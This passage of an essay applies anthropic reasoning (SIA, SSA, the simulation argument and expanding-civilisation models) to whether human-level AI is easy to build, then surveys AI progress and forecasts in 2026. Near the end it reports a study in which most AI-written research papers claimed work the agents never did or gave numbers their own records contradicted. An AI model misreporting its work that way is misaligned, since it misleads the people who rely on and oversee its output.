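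Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If intelligence requires several hard steps, it should appear mostly on planets that stay habitable far longer than Earth. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should then arise after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They propose that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they take, are filling the universe, so any other intelligent life has to evolve before they arrive.

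Their model has three unknowns. They take the number of hard steps from Earth's history, with six as the middle estimate. They get the rate at which loud civilisations appear by assuming that our date is typical for the start of such a civilisation. They estimate the speed of expansion from our not seeing any. The model implies that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

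The estimate of speed weakens the case that spreading AI would be easy to see, because AI travelling at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the light that would reveal it. Almost any expanding civilisation close enough for us to see would already be here, and we would not exist. Hanson and colleagues find that if the speed is within about 25% of the speed of light, a new civilisation is more likely to see an empty sky than not. Expanding AI could therefore be common elsewhere even though nobody at our stage can see it. Under SIA, Olson calculates that the chance of at least one expanding civilisation being visible is 1 − (v/c)³, where v is the expansion speed and c is the speed of light. That is about 88% at half the speed of light and 27% at nine-tenths of it.

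In Hanson and colleagues' model, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if the chance that a civilisation turns loud is below about 1 in 10,000. If that chance were 1 in 100, as on the difficult-engineering hypothesis, only about one galaxy like ours in a hundred would have had another civilisation. The region in the running example, with its hundred civilisations, would then have to contain some ten thousand such galaxies, and taking it over would be a very long process.

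*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) applies SIA at this scale. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage in empty space, q the fraction of them that go on to expand, and v the speed of expansion. The number of people in our position is proportional to γ times the share of space that is still empty, which is e^(−γqv³s), where s depends on the history of the universe. Nobody knows γ to within many powers of ten, so the paper gives each power of ten the same prior weight, which makes the prior proportional to 1/γ. Adding up over all values of γ gives each combination of q and v a weight proportional to 1/(qv³).

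SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. Comparing a q of 0.01 with a q of 0.9, this again favours 0.01 by 90 to 1, although Olson and Ord did not fix the number of civilisations in advance. The term s cancels out, along with our date in cosmic history, so including time does not remove Grace's result. Olson and Ord also find that if q is the product of several independent chances, SIA lowers our estimate of each of them. The chance of building human-level AI and the chance that the AI then spreads could be two of these.

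The same formula divides the prior probability of each speed by v³. If you initially thought maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light were equally likely, SIA would make you 99.9% sure of the lower one. Olson and Ord treat this as a test of SIA and the model. If engineers find that much faster spacecraft are practical, then either SIA or something in the model is probably wrong, and the pessimism about q loses its support too. If a perfect search of the sky found nobody, that would cancel the shift in v but not the shift in q. Only our own successful expansion would cancel the shift in q, and by then the forecast would no longer be needed.

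The Center on Long-Term Risk's model compares the rules directly. It varies eight quantities, including the number of hard steps and the habitability of planets around long-lived stars, and starts from three different sets of priors. When simulated people are left out, the model gives a chance below 0.1% that we are alone in the observable universe under SIA, and between 64% and 92% under SSA with a reference class of civilisations that have not yet expanded. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the same reference class, but the Center could not reproduce their conclusion that we will meet others and suspects an error in their paper. The SSA result changes if planets around long-lived stars can certainly support advanced life. Our early date then needs explaining again, and SSA also favours a universe filling up with expanding civilisations.

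The Center's results under SIA agree with those of Finnveden's 2019 model, which assumes that civilisations spread at 80% of the speed of light. It predicts that, on average, others will already have taken about 95% of the space we could reach by the time we get there.

All of these SIA results exclude the possibility that expansion almost never happens. The Center assumes that at least 1% of civilisations expand. Finnveden assumes at least 1 in 10,000, because if the figure were far lower we could do little to affect the distant future anyway. That is a sensible reason to set the possibility aside when deciding what to do, but it isn't evidence that the possibility is false. Olson and Ord's formula likewise works only if q and v are not too close to zero, and they note that someone who is certain that expansion is negligible should not change their estimates. If a forecaster thinks expansion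 might be impossible for everyone, SIA can move most of the probability to that case, because only the number of suitable planets would then limit how many civilisations are in our position. The odds between easy and difficult engineering would then return almost to even.

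## Allowing for simulated people

An AI that takes over its region prevents later civilisations from evolving there, which is why SIA favoured difficult engineering by 90 to 1. But the same AI could use the region's resources to simulate civilisations at our stage. If the simulated people are conscious and cannot tell their experiences from ours, they are in our position and count under SIA just as evolved people do. They could easily outnumber everyone the AI had prevented from evolving.

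### The simulation argument

Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) sets out the simulation argument, which concerns "posthuman" civilisations that have developed their technology about as far as physics allows. Such a civilisation could simulate its ancestors with very little of its computing power. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a planet-mass computer could simulate every human life so far in one second, using less than a millionth of its power.

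Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, and N the average number of civilisations like ours that each posthuman one simulates. If all these civilisations have about the same number of people, there are fN simulated people for each real one. The simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is therefore:

fN / (fN + 1)

When fN is large, this fraction is close to 1. So at least one of these statements must be true:

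1. Almost no civilisations at our stage become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of civilisations like ours.
3. We are almost certainly in a simulation.

The third statement relies on the same reasoning as Bostrom's dungeon. If 99% of people with experiences like yours are in simulations, you should be 99% confident that you are too, unless you know something else that bears on it. (Bostrom and Kulczycki published a correction in 2011 for cases where the populations differ.) Bostrom does not say which of the three statements is true. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom once put the probability that we are in a simulation at about 20%. More recently, Bostrom (2025) calls it "substantial" in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* and declines to give a number.

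The first statement could be true because human-level AI is difficult to engineer. A simulated person is an artificial mind with human abilities, so a civilisation that never builds human-level AI will not simulate anybody. But the 1% success rate on the difficult-engineering hypothesis may not be low enough. If each successful civilisation simulated a million others, fN would be 10,000, and nearly everyone in our position would still be in a simulation.

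### Simulated people in the thousand-civilisation example

The artificial minds in the running example made no difference under SIA because they knew they were artificial. Simulated people in our position do not know they are simulated, so they do make a difference. They need not be copies of anyone. If a simulated person is as likely as an evolved one to have exactly your memories, the two count equally.

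Suppose that 1% of the artificial minds are simulated people in our position, and that AI still does not spread.

| | Easy engineering | Difficult engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved people in our position | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Simulated people in our position | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
| Total | 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

If 1% of artificial minds are in our position, SIA now favours easy engineering by about 9 to 1. The odds would be only 1.9 to 1 if one in a thousand were, and about 46 to 1 if one in ten were. As in the SSA calculation, the limit is 90 to 1.

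Suppose each successful civilisation simulates 10¹² people, as many as live in ten civilisations. The term fN in Bostrom's formula is then 9 if engineering is easy and 0.1 if it is difficult, so 90% of people are simulated in the easy universe and 9% in the difficult one. Learning that you were not in a simulation would therefore favour difficult engineering by about 9 to 1, whichever rule you use.

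| Rule | Odds on engineering | Chance that you are in a simulation | Odds if you learn that you are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 9 to 1 for easy | 82% | 1 to 1 |
| SSA, people in our position | 1 to 1 | 50% | 9 to 1 for difficult |
| SSA, all minds | 9 to 1 for difficult | 17% | 82 to 1 for difficult |

*Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning should resist the conclusion that they are in a simulation. The last row shows one way doomsday reasoning can count against that conclusion. If the reference class includes all minds, being in our position is evidence against a universe full of AIs, which is the kind of universe with the most simulated people.

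The odds that engineering is easy no longer directly give the odds that humans will build AI, because the future of a simulated civilisation depends on whoever runs the simulation. Under SIA, if simulated civilisations go on to build AI as often as real ones do, the chance that we will is about 81%. If every simulation stops before that point, the chance is about 8%, nearly all of it from the possibility that we are real and engineering is easy.

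The lower figure can't be dismissed. A simulated civilisation that ran its own simulations would use more and more computing power. Bostrom suggests that the simulators could limit its computing power or end the simulation, so most simulated civilisations would never run genuine simulations. If we are not in a simulation, SIA still gives us a 45.5% chance of building human-level AI.

### The reply to Grace

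Suppose that in the pre-emption example, where the first of up to 1,000 civilisations to build human-level AI takes the whole region, the AI then simulates a million civilisations like ours. If each civilisation has a chance p of building AI, the probability that one of them eventually takes the region is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and the expected number of simulated civilisations is a million times that.

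| Chance that each civilisation builds AI | Chance that somebody takes the region | Evolved civilisations at our stage | Simulated civilisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Almost 100% | 1.1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| 0.01 | 99.996% | 100 | 999,957 | 1,000,057 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 632 | 632,000 | 633,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

SIA favours chances of 0.9 and 0.01 almost equally. The lower chance still allows 90 times as many evolved civilisations, and Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead relies on this difference. But the extra 99 civilisations are negligible beside a million simulated ones, and an AI claims the region either way. If the chance is one in a million, the region usually stays unclaimed and nobody runs the simulations, so SIA favours 0.9 over that chance by about 500 to 1.

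In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which is based on interviews with Shulman, Mark Xu replies that Grace's argument assumes everyone in our position evolved rather than being simulated. Once simulated people count, SIA favours hypotheses on which expanding civilisations claim most of the available resources and use some of them for simulations. Civilisations expand quickly compared with the time they take to evolve, so roughly one success in each region is enough to claim most of its resources, and more frequent success adds almost nothing.

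Xu and Shulman illustrate the size of the effect with a civilisation spread across many galaxies. Suppose it creates a trillion times as many people in our position per galaxy as there would be if civilisations were common but never expanded. SIA then favours expansion by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Shulman and Bostrom had already suggested in a footnote that simulations might make Grace's argument irrelevant. They also argue that SIA favours feasible AI, since advanced AI would make it easier to create enormous simulated populations. This is a reason to prefer the table's upper rows to the bottom one, but it does not help to decide between 0.9 and 0.01.

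Grace's pessimistic result still holds for anyone who is not in a simulation. If you learned that you were one of the evolved people, only their column would matter, and SIA would again favour 0.01 over 0.9 by 90 to 1. But if you start from even odds on those two values, SIA gives you only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an evolved person.

Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA and prefer something closer to Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. They add that Neal's full non-indexical conditioning is self-undermining, because it works only if duplicates of you are unlikely, yet it predicts vast numbers of them.

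The figure of a million simulated civilisations was arbitrary, and an SIA user has no obvious place to stop raising it. Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA also favours larger estimates of the simulators' resources. For example, a one-in-a-million chance that each AI simulates 10¹⁵ civilisations would outweigh the original assumption by a thousand to one.

### Whether anyone would create them

Simulated people count only if they are conscious. Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that they would be. He relies on the view, which he says most philosophers of mind accept, that a mind can exist in any material that carries out the right kind of computation. Simulated people are supposed to behave as real people would, so the computations behind their behaviour would have to closely match those in a human mind.

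That last step is less secure for people who appear only briefly. Bostrom suggests that a simulation might model a few important people fully and fill in everyone else with methods that need less computation and produce no conscious experience. A simulated world could then appear to have eight billion inhabitants but contain only a handful of observers.

A separate objection is that simulating our world would take too many resources. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that physical limits make it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that this assumes a fully detailed simulation, when simulators would need only enough detail to convince the people inside. They could leave out distant or microscopic objects until someone looked, and if anyone noticed a mistake, they could edit that person's memory or restart from an earlier point. The same computing power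 could also run far more of these simplified simulations than fully detailed ones.

Perhaps the simulators could run such simulations but would have no reason to. A participant in the online discussion *Are we so good to simulate* points out that a deceived mind takes about as many resources to run as one in touch with the real world, and asks why a future civilisation would devote far more resources to the deceived ones. This is a good objection to the idea that most future minds will be deceived, but SIA does not depend on that idea. Minds that know they live in the future are not in our position, so the relevant comparison is between the number of deceived people and the number of evolved people at our stage. In the first calculation, only 1% of artificial minds were deceived.

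There is also a moral objection, which *Is our universe a Newcomb’s paradox simulation* attributes to Magnus Vinding. He argues that simulated worlds would probably be utopias, and ours is not, so it is probably not simulated. If he is right about the simulators' motives, nobody would simulate a history with as much suffering as ours, and the second of Bostrom's three statements is true. But nearly all AIs would have to refrain from running such simulations. If only one AI in a thousand ran the million simulations, there would still be about a thousand simulated civilisations per region, and SIA's odds for difficult engineering would be only 1.1 to 1.

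Doubts about consciousness, cost and motive all reduce the expected number of simulated people, which is the number SIA uses. The table shows how strong those doubts would have to be to restore Grace's result when AI takes over its region.

| Chance that a given AI creates a million conscious simulated civilisations | SIA's odds for difficult engineering |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.01 to 1 |
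| 1 in 10,000 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 in a million | 48 to 1 |
| 0 | 90 to 1 |

Grace's argument therefore has much force for an SIA user only if they are extraordinarily confident that simulations won't happen. SSA is less extreme because, with people in our position as the reference class, someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that simulated people will ever exist can be at most 10% confident of being one.

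### Sawing off the branch

Our evidence that future civilisations could run simulations comes from our own physics and computers. If we are in a simulation, the physics and computers of the real world might be nothing like ours. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, compares the simulation argument to someone sawing off the branch they are sitting on. A computer that fits inside our universe can only simulate a smaller one. Anyone simulating us therefore presumably lives in a universe larger than ours, in which case they are not our descendants.

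To fix this, Aaronson thinks we would need a prior over all the places we might occupy in a chain of simulations within simulations, and he does not have one. He knows that our universe might be a low-resolution approximation, but he finds such ways around the problem confusing. One commenter asks how any program could keep the details consistent without computing the whole universe, and suggests that such a method would be useful to climate scientists. Another points out that video games already draw the night sky as a flat picture. This is enough for a player who glances up, but it would be harder to fool astronomers this way.

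The problem also affects the comparison between easy and difficult engineering. Both hypotheses are about real civilisations, and the starting odds came from evidence about octopuses, fossils and the age of the Earth. If we are simulated, that evidence applies to the real world only to the extent that the simulators modelled our history on something real. They probably would if they were studying their own past, but might not if they were writing fiction.

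Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the third of his statements is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable, and the original argument shows that at least one of the three is probably true. This defends the three-way conclusion but gives no reason to believe that we are in a simulation. The second case assumes that we are not, so it can only support one of the other two statements, both of which concern what stops civilisations from running simulations.

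Thomas offers a more careful argument that we probably are in a simulation. He asks what ratio of simulated to real people you should expect *if you are not in a simulation*. Your evidence about physics and computing is then evidence about the real world, so you can use it without contradiction. He proves that the odds that you are in a simulation are at least as high as this expected ratio, provided you have little further evidence on the matter.

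In his example, if you are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody runs any simulations and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every real one. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the possibility that there are simulations and you are real has a weight of 1, the possibility that there are no simulations has a weight of 9, and the possibility that you are in one has a weight of 100. The odds that you are in a simulation are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though you would have thought simulations unlikely if you had been sure you were real.

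The chance that you are in a simulation depends on what you should believe about engineering if you are real. In the thousand-civilisation example without spreading, there are 9 simulated people for each evolved one if engineering is easy and 0.1 if it is difficult. An SIA user who supposes that they are real keeps even odds between the hypotheses, so the expected ratio is 4.55, which gives the 82% chance of being in a simulation found earlier. An SSA user whose reference class is people in our position treats being real as evidence that favours difficult engineering by 9 to 1, so the expected ratio is only 0.98 and the chance of being in a simulation is about 50%. Thomas's method avoids using untrustworthy evidence, but it does not settle the dispute between SIA and SSA.

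Thomas's argument also depends on how you describe your evidence. The universe seems to have been vast and mostly lifeless for billions of years, and few simulators would bother to simulate all that empty space and time. If you *know* that the universe really is like this, you have strong evidence that you are not in a simulation. Thomas tentatively replies that your evidence may be only that the universe appears this way, which would be equally true in a simulation.

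Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* reports the astronomer David Kipping's calculation that creating conscious simulations ourselves would change the odds from slightly better than even that we are real to near certainty that we are not. Thomas disagrees, because most simulated worlds may contain no simulations of their own. He imagines a real world that runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more. If all these worlds have equal populations, the odds that you are in a simulation start at 10,100 to 1. Finding that your world contains simulations would lower them to 100 to 1, because it rules out the 10,000 worlds that contain none.

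### Living at the dawn of AI

Another argument is that our place in history is evidence that we are in a simulation. *Our time in history as evidence for simulation theory* traces it to *Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics*, a 2012 talk by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a forum post, applies it to people who work on AI safety. About 100 billion humans have lived, and the post supposes that you are among the first thousand to try to influence the creation of superintelligent AI. If you are a random real human, the chance of being in that group is one in a hundred million. If AIs often simulate the people who influenced the creation of AI, the chance is much higher for a random simulated human.

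The post suggests that a superintelligence might want to know what other superintelligences exist in the universe, to prepare for enemies or trading partners. It could find out by simulating many versions of how a civilisation comes to build AI. *Our Reality* proposes the same motive and predicts that the simulation will end or restart after humans either lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they never create one.

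For most people the argument is much weaker than the figure of one in a hundred million suggests. About eight billion people are alive today, or 8% of everyone who has ever lived. Even if every simulation were set in our time, simply living now would multiply the odds of being in one by only about 12.

That can still change how the hypotheses compare. Suppose all the simulated people in the example without spreading live at the dawn of AI, as do 8% of the evolved people. The easy universe then has 9.08 × 10¹⁴ people in this narrower position, and the difficult one has 1.8 × 10¹³. SIA's odds for easy engineering rise from 9:1 to about 50:1, and the chance that you are in a simulation rises to 98%.

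Some objections to the argument concern hindsight. Everyone has something extraordinary about them, and a commenter on the post about thinking about AI points out that if your name is Alex, the probability that your name is Alex is 1. The author replies that an outside observer wouldn't pick out Alex's name but would pick out the people who shaped the most important event in history. That is a fair answer if AI is that event. It is less convincing as support for any particular person's belief that they are one of those people, since many people in many periods have believed something similar.

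*Our time in history as evidence for simulation theory* raises the worry that a Neolithic farmer would not have taken their own period as evidence against being in a simulation. A farmer who knew the argument should have done so, because if living now makes a simulation more likely, living at some other time must make it less likely.

Being an unusual person within our period is even weaker evidence of being in a simulation. Bostrom says that someone like Elon Musk might have extra reason to believe he is in one if simulators often leave ordinary people out. But a simulation of the whole world would contain famous and obscure people in the same proportions as reality, so fame would not be evidence either way. Thomas likewise notes that an uninteresting life could be part of a simulation run for the sake of more interesting ones.

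The weakest premise is that a superintelligence would have a motive to simulate people. Another commenter on the forum post sees no reason for it to simulate whole, inefficient human minds to investigate anything. It might predict what kinds of AI other civilisations build from general principles, as an engineer can predict how a bridge will behave without simulating every atom. If so, it would simulate few or no conscious people living at the dawn of AI.

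The simulators' motive also affects what we should expect to happen next. A simulation meant to discover what kind of AI a civilisation builds has to run until the AI exists. In the dawn-of-AI version of the example, SIA gives us about an 88% chance of building human-level AI if such simulations are faithful. If the simulators are interested only in the years before AI, or stop early to save computing power, the chance is below 1%, even though easy engineering is 98% likely.

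## Counting our own progress in AI as evidence

Every comparison so far has relied on the fact that we have not yet built human-level AI. Researchers have been trying to build it for about seventy years, and their results are also evidence about the easy-engineering and difficult-engineering hypotheses.

### A fair sample of one civilisation

We were bound to find that intelligence had evolved on our planet, but not that AI research would succeed. The people who started the field in the 1950s would have existed even if all their programs and their successors' programs had been useless. Whether humans ever build human-level AI is therefore a fair sample, though only a single one, of what civilisations at our stage achieve.

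The echolocation of bats and dolphins is a fair sample for the same reason. In his talk, Shulman compares a theory on which 1% of planets with civilisations have animals with sonar with one on which 90% do. Finding bats on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1. The thousand-civilisation example uses the same two rates, so building human-level AI would favour easy engineering by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning only to evolution. Extending it to AI is an inference, but a small one, because AI has even less to do with the causes of our existence than bats have.

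A selection effect could still arise from who asks how often AI research succeeds. Civilisations whose AI research goes nowhere may produce few people who ask. If only civilisations with promising research produce such people, everyone who asks will see promising research, whichever hypothesis is true. For humans this is a mild worry, because Moravec was already comparing AI to flight in 1976, when computers could do very little.

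Survival makes this evidence harder to interpret. If human-level AI usually killed its makers at once, hardly any evolved beings would ever see it succeed, and those still alive would know only that it had not happened yet. The absence of AI so far would then be weaker evidence for difficult engineering than it seems, much as fossil records understate disasters that leave no observers. The update is simplest to calculate if we assume that the makers live long enough to notice what they have built.

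### If humans had already succeeded

Suppose humans build human-level AI tomorrow. In the running example, the probability of this was 90% if engineering is easy and 1% if it is difficult, so the likelihood ratio is 90 to 1 under every rule. The conclusions still differ because the rules start from different odds.

| Rule | Odds before | Odds after we succeed | Chance that another civilisation succeeds |
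|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, people at our stage | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 for easy | 89% |
| SIA, if AI stays at home | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 for easy | 89% |
| SSA, all minds including AIs | 82 to 1 for difficult | 1.1 to 1 for easy | 48% |
| SIA, if AI takes over its region | 90 to 1 for difficult | 1 to 1 | 45.5% |

If the reference class includes AIs, our success almost exactly cancels SSA's earlier support for difficult engineering. The number of AIs is proportional to the number of civilisations that build them, so evolved people whose civilisation succeeds make up about the same share of all minds in both universes. That share is 1 in 1,001 if engineering is easy and 1 in 1,100 if it is difficult.

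If AI takes over its region, SIA ends at even odds for a similar reason. Under either hypothesis, almost exactly one civilisation in each region builds AI. That civilisation is usually the first to arise if engineering is easy, and on average about the hundredth if engineering is difficult. The same number of people therefore see their own civilisation succeed under both hypotheses.

So even if we built human-level AI, some reasoners would still think it equally likely that other civilisations usually build it and that they usually don't.

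If some people are simulated, the odds also depend on whether simulated civilisations go on to build AI. In the version of the example where 1% of artificial minds are simulated people in our position and AI does not spread, the odds under SIA were already about 9 to 1 in favour of easy engineering. If simulated civilisations build AI as often as real ones do, our success would raise the odds to about 820 to 1. If every simulation stops before AI is built, our success would prove that we are not in one, so only evolved people would count and the odds would be 90 to 1.

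A permanent failure to build human-level AI would be weaker evidence than a success. Its probability is 10% if engineering is easy and 99% if it is difficult, so it would favour difficult engineering by 9.9 to 1. It would also be harder to recognise, because a civilisation that has not built human-level AI may only need more time, and neither hypothesis includes a time limit.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

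AI does not yet match people in virtually all domains, but in some it far outperforms most people. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version written for Lean, a program that checks every step. Aaronson reported on his blog that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

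AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That is a sixteenfold increase, though the model still fell short on most projects.

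METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the longest such task at an hour and a half in April 2026. In May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, and developers have released stronger models since.

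AI research is the task that matters most to forecasters, because AI that could do it might supply whatever is still missing for human-level AI. OpenAI reports that its agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But they fail three-quarters of the hardest programming tasks that involve running models efficiently, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

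The record is worse when nobody has defined success in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, along with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

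According to the logs, the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it. They left more than half their budget for running the model unused, even though their papers did not meet their own standard.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The models were Claude Opus 4.8 and, in a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models have overtaken both. But two other tests from October 2026 support the same conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently found. At best, the agents achieved 15% of the improvement, despite using thousands of dollars'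 worth of computing. This is a demanding standard, since most human researchers would not make such a discovery on request either.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested AI agents on research in other sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an idea for a follow-up to an existing paper, with a list of conditions that the follow-up had to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 follow-ups each, and none of the 135 met every condition. Requiring every condition is strict, but that does not explain why 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check. Most often, they failed because they claimed work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that its own records contradicted.

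In these results, AI tends to do best where mistakes show up quickly, as in a computer-checked proof or a program that has to run, and worst where it has to decide what is worth trying and when to give up. If the difficult-engineering hypothesis is true because of a technical obstacle, the obstacle could plausibly be in making those decisions. If the easy-engineering hypothesis is true, this gap in performance should close as the methods improve.

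### How far forecasters think we have to go

The prominent forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher standard than human-level AI.

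Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it historically has, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

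Such a surprise is a reason both to expect AI sooner and to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model but reached no firm conclusion about where it was. Their forecasts also depend heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR's own range is wide enough that the acceleration could be only slight.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel about AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Combining the experts' medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

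The panel answered before most of the year's advances, including those that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts. The experts' median forecast for METR's 80% measure at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Mythos came within twenty minutes of that before the survey closed.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives no date. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. For this they cite the experiment with the two rejected papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run, so their view is not independent evidence. They also argue that slow-moving institutions will limit how fast AI changes society. That may well be right, but a civilisation that builds human-level AI still counts as a success here, even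 if it is slow to use it.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review adds that people in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, and that too few such forecasts have reached their predicted dates for anyone to check who is reliable.

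Forecasts have also changed quickly with new results. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group was looking for a better way to predict that milestone than METR's task lengths, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to replacing the programmers, or whether any finite length would (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

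The difference between 2027 and 2050 hardly matters here, because both hypotheses are about whether evolved intelligent beings ever build human-level AI. Even under the slower forecast, humans have a good chance of building it this century. That chance is much closer to the 90% success rate under easy engineering than to the 1% under difficult engineering.

### Updating on partial progress

The likelihood ratio of 90 to 1 applies only once we have built human-level AI. To update on our progress so far, we need to know how often civilisations that never build it still get as far as we have.

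Suppose every civilisation that eventually builds human-level AI first reaches the level of AI that humans have in late 2026, and one in five of those that never do also reaches it. If engineering is easy, the probability that a civilisation reaches this level is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If engineering is difficult, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208. Our progress is therefore about 4.4 times as likely if engineering is easy. Under SSA with people at our stage as the reference class, the odds of easy engineering rise from even to 4.4 to 1, and the chance that humans build human-level AI rises from 45.5% to 81%.

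The one in five is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. The next table varies it and adds a second starting point, the 2% that SSA gives when the reference class includes AIs. (SIA gives almost the same 2% if AI takes over its region.)

| Share of failing civilisations that get this far | Likelihood ratio for easy engineering | Our chance, starting from 45.5% | Our chance, starting from 2% |
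|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 to 1 | 45.5% | 2% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.9 to 1 | 63% | 4% |
| 1 in 5 | 4.4 to 1 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 45 to 1 | 99% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82 to 1 | 99.9% | 95% |

A shortcut gives the last two columns. A civilisation that will succeed is certain to reach our level of progress, and one that will fail has a probability *s* of reaching it, so learning that we have reached it multiplies the odds of failure by *s*. If *s* is one in five, the odds of failure fall to a fifth of what they were.

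Someone might choose a high value of *s* because early progress is often the easy part. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are soon gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in today's money produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put in far more money and labour, and the progress from each unit of research fell eighteenfold.

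Thorstad also warns against extending a rapid trend into the future. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population was projected to become infinite by 2026. He is arguing against the claim that AI will quickly and greatly surpass human intelligence, and he is willing to grant that it may approach the human level. But the same reasoning applies to the last stretch before that level. If the remaining problems are much harder than those researchers have solved, many civilisations could get as far as we have and then stall.

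The evidence for a low value of *s* is that AI has begun to help with the research. Progress need not slow if the number of capable researchers grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. METR's estimate suggests that this is happening at one company. The agents' failures on open-ended research are a reason for caution, because the agents have so far helped most with engineering.

Some non-technical causes of failure arise only late in AI's development. A civilisation is most likely to ban AI permanently once the technology has become frightening, or to destroy itself with AI once the technology has become powerful. If most failures happen that way, nearly every civilisation that fails will first get about as far as we have. Then *s* is close to 1, and even spectacular technical progress is weak evidence that we will succeed. Lifland and colleagues already want companies to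 pause or slow frontier AI development, though a pause would count as a failure only if it never ended.

### What one civilisation cannot show

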